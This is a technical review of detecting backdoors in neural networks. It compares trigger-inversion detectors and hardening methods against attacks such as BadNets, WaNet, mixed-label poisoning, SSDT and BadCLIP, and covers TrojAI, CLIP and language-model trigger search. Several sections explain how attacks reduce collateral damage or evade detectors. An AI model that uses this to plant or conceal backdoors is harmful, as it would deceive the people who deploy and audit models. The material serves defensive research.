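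For another attack, SCAR, Wang and Zhao tested a simplified version at several trigger strengths. They measured how much the trigger increased the clean teacher's predictions of the target class, and how often it worked on a student of the attacked teacher:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Increase on the clean teacher (percentage points) | Success on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 14 | 4% |
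| 16/255 | 70 | 33% |
| 24/255 | 88 | 61% |
| 32/255 | 90 | 87% |

The attack succeeded only with triggers already powerful on a clean model. When Wang and Zhao substituted a trigger with little effect on clean models, it worked on only about 2% of images in the student models. They conclude that the attack mainly hides an ordinary UAP in the teacher, and that distillation reveals it.

The BackWeak attack uses a trigger designed to have almost no effect before the model is fine-tuned on poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 4.9% on the clean teacher model and nearly 100% after fine-tuning. An unoptimised white 5 by 5 patch increased predictions of the target class by only 0.6 percentage points on the clean teacher but worked on 98.5% of images after fine-tuning. In both cases, fine-tuning clearly created the trigger's effect.

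Even if a trigger is weak on a clean model, its target class may be easy to reach there, because a different pattern might work. ADBA's trigger shows that a class such as "airplane" can be reached with a small perturbation before an attacker modifies the model. Distance measurements therefore need a clean model for comparison, even when the trigger has no effect on that model.

### Suppressing a class's own features

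A detector would have less trouble with natural routes into a class if it could ignore the features that the class's ordinary members share. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) reason that an input can reach the target class through either the trigger's features or the class's own features, but can reach a clean class only through that class's own features. Their method, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), discourages the use of a class's own features in the detector's search.

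They derive it for a linear classifier that gives each class k the score w_k·y, where y is the input. Suppose that, for each class, a detector looks for the input of length 1 with the highest score, and flags the class if that score is unusually large. That input points in the same direction as w_k, so its score is the length of w_k.

For a clean class, Yang and colleagues assume that w_k is a weighted sum of that class's training images. The target class has an extra term from a poisoned image b:

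w_t = (weighted sum of the target's clean images) + αb

If the search covers only inputs orthogonal to all the clean training images of the class under test, every permitted input scores zero for a clean class. For the target class, only b⊥, the part of αb orthogonal to the clean images, contributes to the score. The highest score is therefore the length of b⊥, which is positive.

For example, suppose a clean class with strong features has weights of length 5. The target's own features contribute a vector of length 3, and the trigger contributes one of length 2 at right angles to it. The target's weights then have length √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6, so the clean class looks more suspicious. With the restriction, the clean class scores 0 and the target scores 2.

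The assumptions are stronger than Yang and colleagues suggest. They state that a multi-class perceptron, a simple linear learner, produces weights of this form, but the usual version also subtracts an image from the weights of any class it wrongly assigned the image to. A clean class's weights therefore include images from other classes, and its restricted score need not be zero. The restriction could also remove the target's signal. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class but only 3,072 pixel values per image, so one class's images would normally span the whole space and leave no direction to search.

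The practical method avoids the second problem with a penalty instead of a strict rule, and it works on the network's internal features. Let φ(x) be the features of an image x at the last convolutional layer. For each class t, the method learns a mask v_t, with a value from 0 to 1 for each feature. It chooses the mask so that the network recognises clean images of t from the features the mask keeps, but not from the ones it removes. The penalty for a candidate triggered image x′ is

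C_t(x′) = average of max(0, cos(φ(x′), v_t · φ(x))) over clean images x of class t

where cos is cosine similarity and v_t multiplies the features one by one. The penalty is high when the altered image has the features of ordinary members of t. Features that point the opposite way cost nothing, because max(0, …) replaces a negative similarity with zero.

Neural Cleanse and PT-RED then minimise their usual loss plus λ · C_t(x′), averaged over the images in the search. A search for a clean class should need a larger pattern once it can no longer exploit the class's features with small changes. For the target class, a small pattern should still work because of the trigger.

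Yang and colleagues tested each detector five times on 10 clean and 10 backdoored CIFAR-10 models per attack. They set the poisoning rates as low as they could while keeping the triggers effective, and counted a detection only if the detector identified the correct target class.

| Attack on all classes | Neural Cleanse | With CSO | PT-RED | With CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90% | 100% | 0% | 54% |
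| Chessboard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint patch | 82% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| WaNet | 26% | 54% | 46% | 62% |
| Input-Aware | 44% | 74% | 4% | 12% |
| BPP | 0% | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| Clean models passed | 72% | 70% | 62% | 72% |

The penalty improved detection of several backdoors but did not reliably prevent false alarms. With Neural Cleanse, the share of clean CIFAR-10 models that passed hardly changed. The share rose from 62% to 74% on traffic signs and from 10% to 28% on 40 Tiny-ImageNet classes, where most clean models were still flagged. A class's own features may therefore explain only some of Neural Cleanse's false alarms, or the penalty may not fully suppress those features. The best results came from a different detector, which looks for the input that gives a class the largest lead over all the others. With the penalty, it passed 96% of the clean CIFAR-10 models, up from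 86%.

Yang and colleagues also measured how closely the features of triggered images match the target class's own. This gives some evidence on whether a trigger imitates the class or uses a separate route. The figures below are average similarities to clean images of the target class, computed with the same mask and with negative values set to zero:

| Trigger | Source images without the trigger | Source images with the trigger | Other images of the target class |
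|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| WaNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Input-Aware | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| BPP | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The BadNets and WaNet triggers changed the label without making the images' features at this layer more similar to those of the target class, while the Input-Aware and BPP triggers made them much more similar. A penalty on the target class's own features should therefore separate BadNets and WaNet triggers from natural routes to the class more cleanly than it separates the other two.

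But another experiment complicates this explanation. Yang and colleagues built a trigger from pieces of a dog's face, with "dog" as the target class, so that it would contain exactly the features the penalty suppresses. At the strongest setting, triggered images were almost as similar to the target class (0.64) as real dogs were (0.67). With the penalty, the largest-lead detector still caught 90% of the backdoors. Either the trigger added some feature that real dogs lack, or the detector can succeed even when the penalty fails to separate the trigger from the features of real dogs.

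### Pushing clean classes apart

Another response is to change the clean models. *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines the distance between two classes as the size of the change needed to move a large share of one class's images into the other. It proposes that publishers increase these distances before releasing a model. If all the classes in a clean model are far apart, a shortcut that an attacker plants later should stand out.

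The method is for pervasive triggers, such as warps and colour filters, which change almost the whole image. A fixed encoder turns an image into features, an adjustable layer alters them, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. For a chosen pair of classes, the method tunes the adjustable layer until the model gives altered images of one class the other class's label. It then trains the model on those images with their correct labels and moves on to another pair, favouring pairs whose distance can increase the most.

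In one example, a change of colour tone made an ImageNet network assign 96% of fish photographs to a bird class. The altered images had similar tones to real bird photographs, which again suggests that the network relied on superficial features of its training data. For one of these photographs, the distance was about 20 before any hardening, 23 after training against UAPs, 36 after ordinary adversarial training and 62 after DECK. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had also found that training against UAPs helps only a little. It reduced the share of images that a new UAP could fool from 94% to 76%, and a second round brought no further improvement.

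Across nine datasets, DECK increased class distances by 60% on average and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Tao and colleagues also report that it eliminated all the false alarms of a leading TrojAI scanner.

A larger average distance may help a detector only a little. Suppose hardening multiplied every clean norm in the traffic-sign run of Neural Cleanse by 1.6 and left the target's norm unchanged. The median would rise from about 64 to 103 and the spread from about 13 to 21, so the anomaly index would increase only from 3.65 to 4.1. To make the target much clearer, hardening has to lengthen the shortest clean distances the most, so that the clean distances become more alike.

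DECK also removes planted backdoors, cutting the average success rate of six pervasive triggers from 99% to 2%. A defender who hardens a suspect model before scanning it may therefore remove the backdoor the scan is meant to find. The proposal helps with detection only if the publisher hardens the model before the attacker poisons it.

*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) found that making a network more resistant to adversarial examples made it more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. The review summary from NeurIPS, which published the paper, gives a narrower interpretation, that robust networks rely on different features from ordinary ones and therefore tend to pick up triggers that appear consistently with one class. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* found that the effect of adversarial training depends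 on the type and size of the perturbations and on the trigger, which also limits the claim.

Weng and colleagues' finding is compatible with DECK's proposal, because they studied how readily a network learns a backdoor, whereas DECK increases the distances between clean classes. If a hardened network learns the trigger easily and its clean classes stay far apart, the target class should be easier to detect. If the network also becomes less sensitive to small patterns, the distance to the target class may increase too. The TrojAI results give some reason for caution, because the clean models that most teams misjudged tended to have had more adversarial training.

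## Backdoors that leave no small universal perturbation

A backdoor can go undetected when small universal perturbations also lead to clean classes, because its target class then looks normal. It can also go undetected when its target class looks distant, either because no small universal perturbation leads there or because the search fails to find one. The chance of missing a backdoor depends largely on the kind of trigger.

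### Triggers that cover the whole image

If a trigger changes every pixel, its size may be a very loose upper bound on the distance to the target class. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that Neural Cleanse can miss triggers spread across the input.

Backdoors triggered by image filters are a clear example. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks with a small yellow patch as the trigger and 20 with an Instagram filter called 1977. Neural Cleanse detected 19 of the patch backdoors but only 2 of the filter backdoors. The patterns it recovered sent 92% of images to the target class in the patch networks and 64% in the filter networks, so it had not found a small fixed pattern that could replace the filter.

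The search can still detect a backdoor whose trigger covers the whole image. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 60 CIFAR-10 networks with a Blended trigger, and Neural Cleanse detected 59. The Blended trigger mixes the same picture into every poisoned image, so a network can learn to respond to a piece of it or to a fainter copy. A filter, by contrast, computes each new colour from the old one, so its effect on the pixels differs from image to image. This may leave no fixed pattern for the search to shrink.

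### Triggers that work from only some classes

A trigger trained on one source class often creates a small universal perturbation because of collateral damage to other classes, but it need not. Yang and colleagues designed a mixed-label attack that reduces this damage. The attack adds the trigger to training images from the source class, which get the target label as usual, and to images from the remaining classes, which keep their correct labels. The network therefore learns to respond to the trigger mainly when it appears on images from the source class.

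The table compares ordinary poisoning with the mixed-label attack for CIFAR-10 backdoors with one source class. Collateral damage is the share of triggered images from the other classes to which the model assigns the target label. The last three columns give detection rates for Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and the largest-lead detector.

| Trigger | Collateral damage | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | Largest lead |
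|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 54% → 25% | 94% → 48% | 10% → 12% | 66% → 40% |
| Chessboard | 58% → 24% | 70% → 42% | 100% → 90% | 32% → 0% |
| Single pixel | 36% → 4% | 78% → 10% | 100% → 84% | 68% → 20% |
| Faint patch | 42% → 6% | 60% → 48% | 90% → 78% | 52% → 12% |

The triggers still worked on 90% to 94% of images from the source class, so weaker backdoors do not explain the missed detections. Neural Cleanse, which needs one pattern for all the other classes, lost 39 percentage points on average. PT-RED, which searches each pair of classes separately, lost only 9. One would expect this if the source class stayed close to the target while the other classes moved away. PT-RED's poor results on the BadNets patch have a different cause, since they were just as poor under ordinary poisoning.

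Yang and colleagues also varied the number of correctly labelled triggered images while keeping the number of mislabelled ones fixed. As the correctly labelled images increased from none to three times the number of mislabelled ones, collateral damage from the BadNets patch fell from 54% to 12%. Detection by the largest-lead method, with their penalty on the class's own features, fell from 96% to 46%. The trigger's success rate on the source class fell only from 92% to 89%.

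A backdoor can cause less collateral damage without becoming harder to detect. On traffic signs with seven source classes, the mixed-label attack cut the single-pixel trigger's collateral damage from 86% to 4%, yet Neural Cleanse's detection rate rose slightly, from 40% to 44%. Each of these rates comes from only ten models, so small differences mean little.

### Warps and patterns made for each image

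A warp's pixel changes can add up to a large L1 norm, and Wei's measurements of WaNet show that single pixel values can also change by several times the usual PGD limit of 8/255. An Input-Aware pattern may be small, but it bounds the distance to the target class only for the image it was made for.

In Xu, Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks, Neural Cleanse detected all 20 BadNets backdoors, but only 11 of 20 WaNet backdoors and none of the 20 Input-Aware or 20 BPP backdoors. It had no false positives on the 20 clean models.

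A small pattern may still exist where these searches failed. Tao and colleagues' improved search detected four WaNet models that Neural Cleanse had missed, and Universal Soldier identified the right class in all 15 of its Input-Aware models. The shape of the loss also affects whether a search succeeds. Reese and colleagues describe work in the TrojAI programme which found that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around triggered inputs, and that this helps a gradient search find the trigger.

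WaNet, the Input-Aware attack and the mixed-label attack all train on correctly labelled images that are close to triggered ones. WaNet uses images with other warps, the Input-Aware attack uses images with another image's trigger, and the mixed-label attack uses images with the right trigger on the wrong class. The network has to keep these images out of the target region, which could explain much of the lost signal. BadNets training has no such restriction, so a pattern smaller than the trigger may also work.

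### Triggers that are already in the scene

A semantic trigger is a feature that some inputs have naturally, so the attacker does not have to alter the input to use the backdoor. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* gives the examples of a car in a rare colour and a film review that contains a certain name. A physical trigger also requires no edit to the digital image, because a real object in front of the camera activates it.

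Formally, *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* replaces the trigger pattern with a test, Bd(x), that is true if the input has the backdoor feature. For a semantic trigger, the inputs that pass the test are part of the ordinary data, but they must be a small part, because the model would otherwise lose accuracy on its main task.

The bound on the target class's distance depends on the trigger size |T|, which is undefined for a semantic trigger such as a rare car colour. Photographs of two different cars in that colour may differ in almost every pixel, and neither is an altered version of the other. The target class could still be close if the network has learned to respond to the colour itself, since a small coloured patch might then activate the backdoor on any image. This would need to be tested by experiment. The tests of Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN described here all use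 triggers that the attacker adds to a digital image, so they give no detection rate for semantic triggers.

### Measuring the shortcut in feature space

Defenders can reply that a trigger may change an image's pixels a lot and still cause a small, regular change inside the network. Wang, Mei and colleagues built a detector called FeatureRE on this idea in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022). They reason that a trigger which works on any image must set some internal features to values that produce the target label regardless of the other features.

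FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part turns an image x into features a, and the second turns the features into class scores. The method then edits the features in the same way that Neural Cleanse edits pixels:

a′ = (1 − m) · a + m · p

Here the mask m selects a few features, and p contains the values that replace them. Wang, Mei and colleagues use the term "hyperplane" for the set of all feature vectors that match p on the selected features, though strictly this set is an intersection of hyperplanes when m selects more than one feature. If the backdoor works as they expect, the features of triggered images should all lie close to this set, and moving a clean image's features into it should produce the target label.

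A search over features alone could return values that no real image produces. FeatureRE therefore also trains a small image-editing network F, which plays the part of the trigger, and sets p to the average selected features of the edited images. The search has three limits:

- The edited image F(x) must stay close to x in pixel values.
- The selected features must vary little from one edited image to another.
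- The mask may cover at most about 5% of the features, which is around 410 of the 8,192 in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

FeatureRE reports a backdoor if replacing the features makes the model classify more than 80% of images as the target class. It uses the size of the mask the way Neural Cleanse used the L1 norm.

The evidence for the hyperplane came from plots of six backdoored networks, in which most triggered images had similar activity in the neurons most important to the backdoor. Wang, Mei and colleagues chose those neurons using the true trigger, so high activity there is expected, but the similarity between images is informative. They later ran a more direct test in *UNICORN*. In a CIFAR-10 network with a patch trigger, they kept the features tied to the trigger and replaced all the others with those from random clean images. The network still gave the target label 95% of the time.

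### Searching for the space of the trigger

UNICORN, the method from the paper of that name, also searches for the kind of transformation that the attacker used. It describes a triggered image as

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) · φ(x) + m · Δ )

where φ converts the image into another representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. With another φ, a small mask and a fixed pattern can describe a change that affects every pixel. A filter, for example, might become a fixed shift in a few values that describe the image's colour balance.

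UNICORN approximates φ and its inverse with two neural networks and trains them together with the mask and the pattern. Converting an image to the new representation and back must nearly restore it. The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, and the altered image must have a similarity score (SSIM) of at least 0.85 with the original. Another term requires the features tied to the trigger to produce the target label even when the remaining features come from other images. UNICORN flags a model if the recovered trigger works on more than 90% of images for some class.

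Both the new representation and the extra term matter. Without the extra term, the average success rate of UNICORN's recovered triggers fell from 94% to 65% in one set of networks. But adding the term to Neural Cleanse barely helped it distinguish filter-backdoored models from clean ones. Its accuracy rose from 52.5% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%, because it still searched for a small change in pixels, which cannot express a filter.

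### What happened in later tests

Xu, Liu and colleagues retested both methods in 2024. The table gives the number of models flagged out of 20, all ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. "Original" means the result in the paper that introduced the method, and a dash means that test did not include the trigger.

| Trigger | FeatureRE, original | FeatureRE, 2024 | UNICORN, original | UNICORN, 2024 | Neural Cleanse, 2024 |
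|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 20 | 14 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Blended | – | 20 | – | 19 | 20 |
| 1977 or similar filter | 18 | – | 20 | – | – |
| WaNet | 18 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 11 |
| Input-Aware | 19 | 15 | – | 11 | 0 |
| BPP | – | 12 | – | 17 | 0 |
| None (clean model) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

FeatureRE and UNICORN kept their main advantage over Neural Cleanse, finding many warping, per-image and colour-reducing backdoors that it missed. However, they produced more false alarms. Across three network architectures, FeatureRE flagged 10 of 60 clean models and UNICORN flagged 20, while Neural Cleanse flagged none.

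UNICORN's false alarms are consistent with the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found in clean CIFAR-10 networks, where faint changes generated by a network had an average success rate above UNICORN's 90% threshold. A more flexible search can find more kinds of trigger, but it can also find more natural backdoors in clean networks.

FeatureRE also missed six BadNets backdoors, all of which Neural Cleanse found. Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute the misses to the weaker trace that a small pixel patch leaves in the network's late features. They trained a mask to separate backdoor features from ordinary ones, then measured how strongly the backdoor features alone led the network away from the correct label. This loss was 0.26 for BadNets and between 2.25 and 2.80 for WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP. A weak trace cannot be the whole reason, though, because the loss was even lower for Blended,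 at 0.20, and FeatureRE detected all 20 of those backdoors.

Some failures of feature-space methods come from how they search for the trigger, as with Neural Cleanse. BTI-DBF, a newer method, uses a mask to separate benign features from backdoor features, but the original version didn't penalize the mask's size. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that the mask tended to grow until it covered nearly all the features, leaving almost none to represent the backdoor. Adding a size penalty raised the number of models detected from 5 to 18 out of 20 for BadNets, and from 0 to all 20 for Blended.

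In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested UNICORN under harder conditions, with low poisoning rates. UNICORN's paper reported 95% accuracy on patch backdoors at a poisoning rate of 5%. At 0.1%, UNICORN detected 54% of BadNets backdoors. It also detected 56% of WaNet, 40% of BPP and 34% of Input-Aware backdoors, and wrongly flagged clean models in 48% of scans. A detection counted only if UNICORN named the right target class, so it still did much better than guessing. The mixed-label attack reduced its detection rate from 80% to 56% for BadNets patches with one source class and from 80% to 42% for single pixels.

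Researchers proposing rival detectors ran both retests, so they had less reason to tune UNICORN and FeatureRE carefully. The direction of the results is still plausible, because both groups found that UNICORN often raised false alarms on models they had trained independently.

Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN each detected 0 of 20 models backdoored with SSDT, an attack whose trigger is source-specific and different for every image. Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to trigger features that are close to ordinary ones. The repaired version of BTI-DBF detected all 20, and so did their own method, BAN. BAN makes small changes to the network's weights, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images, and checks whether the errors gather in one class. In effect, it searches for a small change to the weights, rather than to the image, that makes the network predict the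 target class.

### Whether the claim can still fail

A defender who may choose any space after seeing the backdoor can always find one in which the target class is close. For example, a representation could store the original picture in most of its entries and use one more to record whether the trigger is present. Adding the trigger then changes only that entry, from 0 to 1, even if the trigger changes every pixel. The same is true of clean classes. If one entry stores the kind of object and the rest store the background, changing a single entry turns a dog into an airplane. Every class in every model is therefore close in some space, so no experiment could refute the claim that the target class is close in some space.

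FeatureRE and UNICORN make falsifiable predictions because they fix the permitted transformations, the limits and the threshold before examining a model. They predict that some permitted change will move nearly all images into the target class, and that no permitted change will do so for a clean class. UNICORN's 20 false alarms in 60 clean models count against the second prediction, and the SSDT results count against the first, at least for changes these searches can find. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems show that a small change that moves an image into the target class can exist and still be infeasible to find.

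Detection by these methods depends heavily on the limits on how much the search may change, because a search with loose enough limits can reach clean classes too. The limits also partly bring back the pixel distances that these methods were meant to replace. When Wang, Mei and colleagues loosened FeatureRE's limit on pixel changes from 0.05 to 0.35, the number of Input-Aware backdoors it detected rose from 18 to 20 out of 20, but false alarms rose from 0 to 3 out of 20. Loosening the limit on the feature mask from 3% to 10% had a similar effect.

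Sun and colleagues measure distance by counting the rounds of updates a pattern-generating network needs before the label changes, rather than measuring the pattern itself. This count depends on the generator and its training as well as on the suspect model, so it is meaningful only when compared with the count for clean models under identical settings.

Wang, Mei and colleagues also argue for a stronger prediction, that any backdoor that works reliably in an accurate model must keep its features separate from ordinary ones in the last convolutional layer. To test this, they trained networks with an added loss that pushed the two kinds of features together. FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would again give 50%. The networks' clean accuracy also fell, from 94% to 87%, and the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 94%. They take the last two drops as support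 for their argument.

The loss of accuracy is evidence only about this one way of mixing the features. A backdoor that mixed them without losing accuracy would refute the prediction, provided the defender had chosen the layer and the measure of separation beforehand. Otherwise, a defender could respond to each missed backdoor by switching to another layer, or from features to weights, and no result could count against the prediction.

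## Tests on large model collections, image-text models and language models

Most researchers who propose a detector also train the backdoored models they test it on. But in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, one group built clean and backdoored models, and competing teams wrote detectors without seeing the models used for scoring.

### How TrojAI hid its models

The test builders trained 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them with a backdoor. The models ranged from networks with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each round, the builders released a labelled training set and kept the other models hidden. Teams submitted detectors as self-contained programs, which analysed the hidden models on isolated government machines. Nobody could help a detector or inspect a hidden model by hand.

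Teams still knew more than a typical defender. They could calibrate a detector on labelled models made in the same way as the hidden ones (1,000 in the first image round), whereas someone checking a downloaded model may have nothing to compare it with. Teams could also resubmit after a waiting period and see their new score, so they could tune their detectors to the hidden models to some extent.

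The builders made many of the backdoors hard to find. Some triggers worked on only one source class, and the training data often included those triggers on other classes with correct labels, as in Yang and colleagues' mixed-label attack. Other triggers worked only in a certain colour or position, and a model could have up to four triggers. But Reese and colleagues report that the builders also made the models as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, so that planted triggers would differ more from ordinary adversarial perturbations. Any gap between target classes and clean classes in these models therefore partly results from the test design.

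### How well trigger inversion scored

Reese and colleagues list the AUC of trigger inversion in 17 rounds. The table gives the best score in each:

| Kind of model | Rounds | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Text tasks | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Android malware; network traffic | 2 | 0.99; 0.71 |
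| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

They present the list as evidence that the approach succeeded in more than half of the programme's rounds, so the list probably leaves out many of the failures.

The perfect scores are weak evidence about distance. The method described for the reinforcement-learning rounds measures how strongly an agent's decisions depend on each part of its observations and does not reconstruct a trigger. The language-model round had only 12 hidden models, and the training had made the backdoors conspicuous. For example, given the word "mercury", one model would complete its own trigger phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer".

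The image rounds are more informative because several teams searched the same models. In three of these rounds, a team from Indiana University scored between 0.61 and 0.71, while a team from Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.92. When a search found no unusually close class in a backdoored model, it had often missed one that existed. In an example from the Purdue team, a defender who stopped early would have missed the target class, because it needed a larger pattern than many clean classes through the first five rounds of optimisation and stood out only later.

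To reduce false alarms from natural backdoors, the Purdue team built Ex-Ray, which checks how a recovered pattern works as well as how large it is. For a pair of classes, it finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activity between images of the two classes also swaps the images' labels. If the recovered pattern acts mostly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as a natural difference between the classes. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, which suggests that size alone often did not separate target classes from clean ones.

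The object-detection rounds have the same problem. An object detector finds and labels several objects in one picture, so a search must consider many combinations of objects, classes and positions. Older scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the time limit was 10 minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN first picks the most suspicious combinations and then searches only for polygon-shaped patches. On 594 models, its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification.

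Many of the triggers ODSCAN recovered worked only 50% to 70% of the time, and adversarial patches on clean models could also work more than 50% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also used the model's confidence in its altered labels. High scores in these rounds do not rule out similar patches that target clean classes.

TrojAI's other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model on any input. Reese and colleagues found it fast and most effective on small models when a set of reference models was available, but much weaker on large, complex ones. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew, although it took far more computation. Weight analysis had an advantage in later rounds, where backdoors were added to pretrained models and the weights changed only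 slightly from a known starting point. Detecting a backdoor this way does not show whether a small perturbation can reach its target class, because the backdoor can leave a mark on the weights either way.

### One small perturbation for every class

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a text description of each class. *CLIP-Inspector* tests a version in which the image and text encoders stay fixed and training changes only a small network that adjusts the descriptions to suit each image. The BadCLIP attack plants its backdoor in that network. The trigger hardly changes the image's features, but it shifts the descriptions' features enough to change the label.

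Unlike Neural Cleanse, *CLIP-Inspector* fixes the size of the perturbation and measures how many images the best one can move. For each class c, it looks for the δ that maximises

average over images x of [ score of c on x + δ − highest other score on x + δ ]

with no pixel value changing by more than 4/255. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled photographs of things that belong to none of the classes, and takes only 32 steps. A class looks suspicious if its perturbation works on many new photographs and the search reached it easily.

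The test covered ten datasets, each with one clean model and four backdoored ones. The detector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly and named the right target class in 37 of the 40 backdoored ones. Its AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.50 for Neural Cleanse and 0.69 for Tao and colleagues' improved search. Accuracy is a lenient measure here, because labelling every model backdoored would have been correct for 40 of the 50. The detector labelled nine of the ten clean models correctly, but ten models are too few to estimate its false-alarm rate with any precision.

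The clean classes were much harder to reach than the target classes. In BadCLIP models on four datasets, the perturbation for the target class worked on 91% of images on average, and those for other classes on less than 5%. The low average for other classes could hide one that was easily reached, but on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, none was as easy to reach as the target. In the backdoored models, perturbations for the target classes worked on 73% to 99% of images, and those for the most easily reached clean class on 23% to 28%. In the clean model, the highest rate for any class was 34%.

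This is good evidence that more images can be moved into the target class than into a clean class within a fixed perturbation limit, but it does not measure how much closer the target is. If a limit of 5/255 were enough to move 90% of images into a clean class, that class would be almost as close as the target. Repeating the search at several limits would show how much larger the perturbation has to be for a clean class. The mask norms that *CLIP-Inspector* reports for Neural Cleanse do not show this, because they compare the target with the clean class that needed the largest mask rather than with the nearest one.

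In a further experiment, the attacker tried to narrow the shortcut by training a model with a BadCLIP backdoor to correctly label images containing slightly noisy copies of the trigger. The trigger's average success rate fell from 99% to 64%, but the detector still found eight of the ten backdoors. On ImageNet, the perturbation it recovered worked on 99% of images, while the attacker's trigger worked on only 72%. These rates come from different sets of photographs and are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that rejecting near copies of the trigger left other perturbations of the same size that reliably reached the target class.

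*CLIP-Inspector* also includes a control that earlier repair experiments lacked. Before repair, the attackers' triggers worked 84% of the time on average. The table gives their success after fine-tuning on differently altered images, always with correct labels:

| Images used for fine-tuning | Trigger success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 65% |
| Images with a random perturbation | 53% |
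| Images with a perturbation aimed at another class | 47% |
| Images with the perturbation for the suspected target | 6% |

General resistance to perturbations explains only part of the repair. Fine-tuning on the perturbation for the target class had a much larger effect than fine-tuning on the controls, probably because that perturbation and the trigger share a route through the model. But it also differs from the controls in a simpler way, because fine-tuning on it specifically teaches the model not to give the target label.

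### Letting the perturbation choose the class

CLIP can compare an image with any text, so a defender may have no fixed list of classes to search. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025; not the team behind *Isolate Trigger*) compute one universal perturbation without aiming at a particular class and check which of ImageNet's 1,000 labels CLIP then predicts more often. They take that label as the target and reconstruct a trigger for it with a mask and a pattern. They then find the neurons that react most strongly to the reconstructed trigger and train them to respond to it as they do to clean images.

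They tested six backdoors with "mushroom" as the target. SIG adds faint stripes to the image, and BadEncoder tampers directly with CLIP's image encoder. The attack they call BadCLIP uses a patch and is different from the attack above. The first column of figures shows how much the universal perturbation raises the share of images labelled "mushroom", and the other columns show success rates.

| Backdoor | Rise in "mushroom" labels (points) | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger | Planted trigger, after tuning on the UAP | Planted trigger, after tuning on the recovered trigger |
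|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 39.9 | 87.7% | 83.7% | 23.2% | 0.02% |
| Blended | 61.1 | 96.4% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 0.14% |
| SIG | 37.4 | 82.6% | 76.4% | 58.9% | 0.03% |
| WaNet | 26.4 | 96.2% | 90.8% | 25.7% | 0.09% |
| BadEncoder | 4.2 | 80.1% | 75.6% | 67.1% | 0.02% |
| BadCLIP | 97.2 | 98.4% | 89.7% | 54.3% | 0.49% |

"Mushroom" rose more than any other label in all six models, and an even spread over the 1,000 labels would give each only 0.1% of the images. Untargeted universal perturbations therefore seem to move images toward the target class even with this many labels. The size of the effect is uncertain because Sun and colleagues give no counts for a clean CLIP model, which may have dominant labels of its own. In the BadNets model, "echidna" rose by 23 points and "ocarina" by 19, though neither was a target. The method also removed BadCLIP backdoors aimed at "banana", "lemon"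 and "ski", which suggests that the perturbation does not always lead to "mushroom".

InverTune repaired backdoored models much better than earlier methods did. Against BadCLIP, the trigger still worked on 0.5% of images after InverTune, compared with 17.8% after the best of the four alternatives. Accuracy on clean images fell from 58.3% to 55.3%.

The last two columns of the table help show whether the universal perturbation uses the backdoor. In the Blended model, the perturbation increased the share of "mushroom" labels by 61 points, yet tuning the model on it barely weakened the trigger. A perturbation can evidently push images toward the target class without relying much on the trigger's features. In plots of the BadCLIP model's image features, triggered and adversarially perturbed images formed separate clusters, which is consistent with this. However, the plots reduce many dimensions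 to two, so distances in them are only a rough guide. The table's comparison is also imperfect because only the recovered trigger targeted "mushroom". Tuning on a universal perturbation that also targeted "mushroom" might have removed more of the backdoor.

### Why text changes the search

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A search for an image trigger can brighten a pixel slightly and measure whether the target's score rises, but a search for a text trigger has to swap one whole token for another. A list of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers.

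Two detectors from TrojAI's text rounds get around this by blending tokens during the search. DBS treats each position in the trigger as a weighted mixture of all tokens and gradually forces the weight onto one. PICCOLO also gives every word a probability, but because its search is not expected to recover the exact trigger, it checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the likely words. On 3,839 models, most of them from TrojAI, PICCOLO reached an AUC of about 0.9.

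Distance also means something different for text. If perturbation size is the number of added tokens, the smallest perturbation is one token, and a single ordinary word can push a text towards a class. For example, adding "magnificent" to a hostile film review makes a model with no backdoor more likely to classify it as positive.

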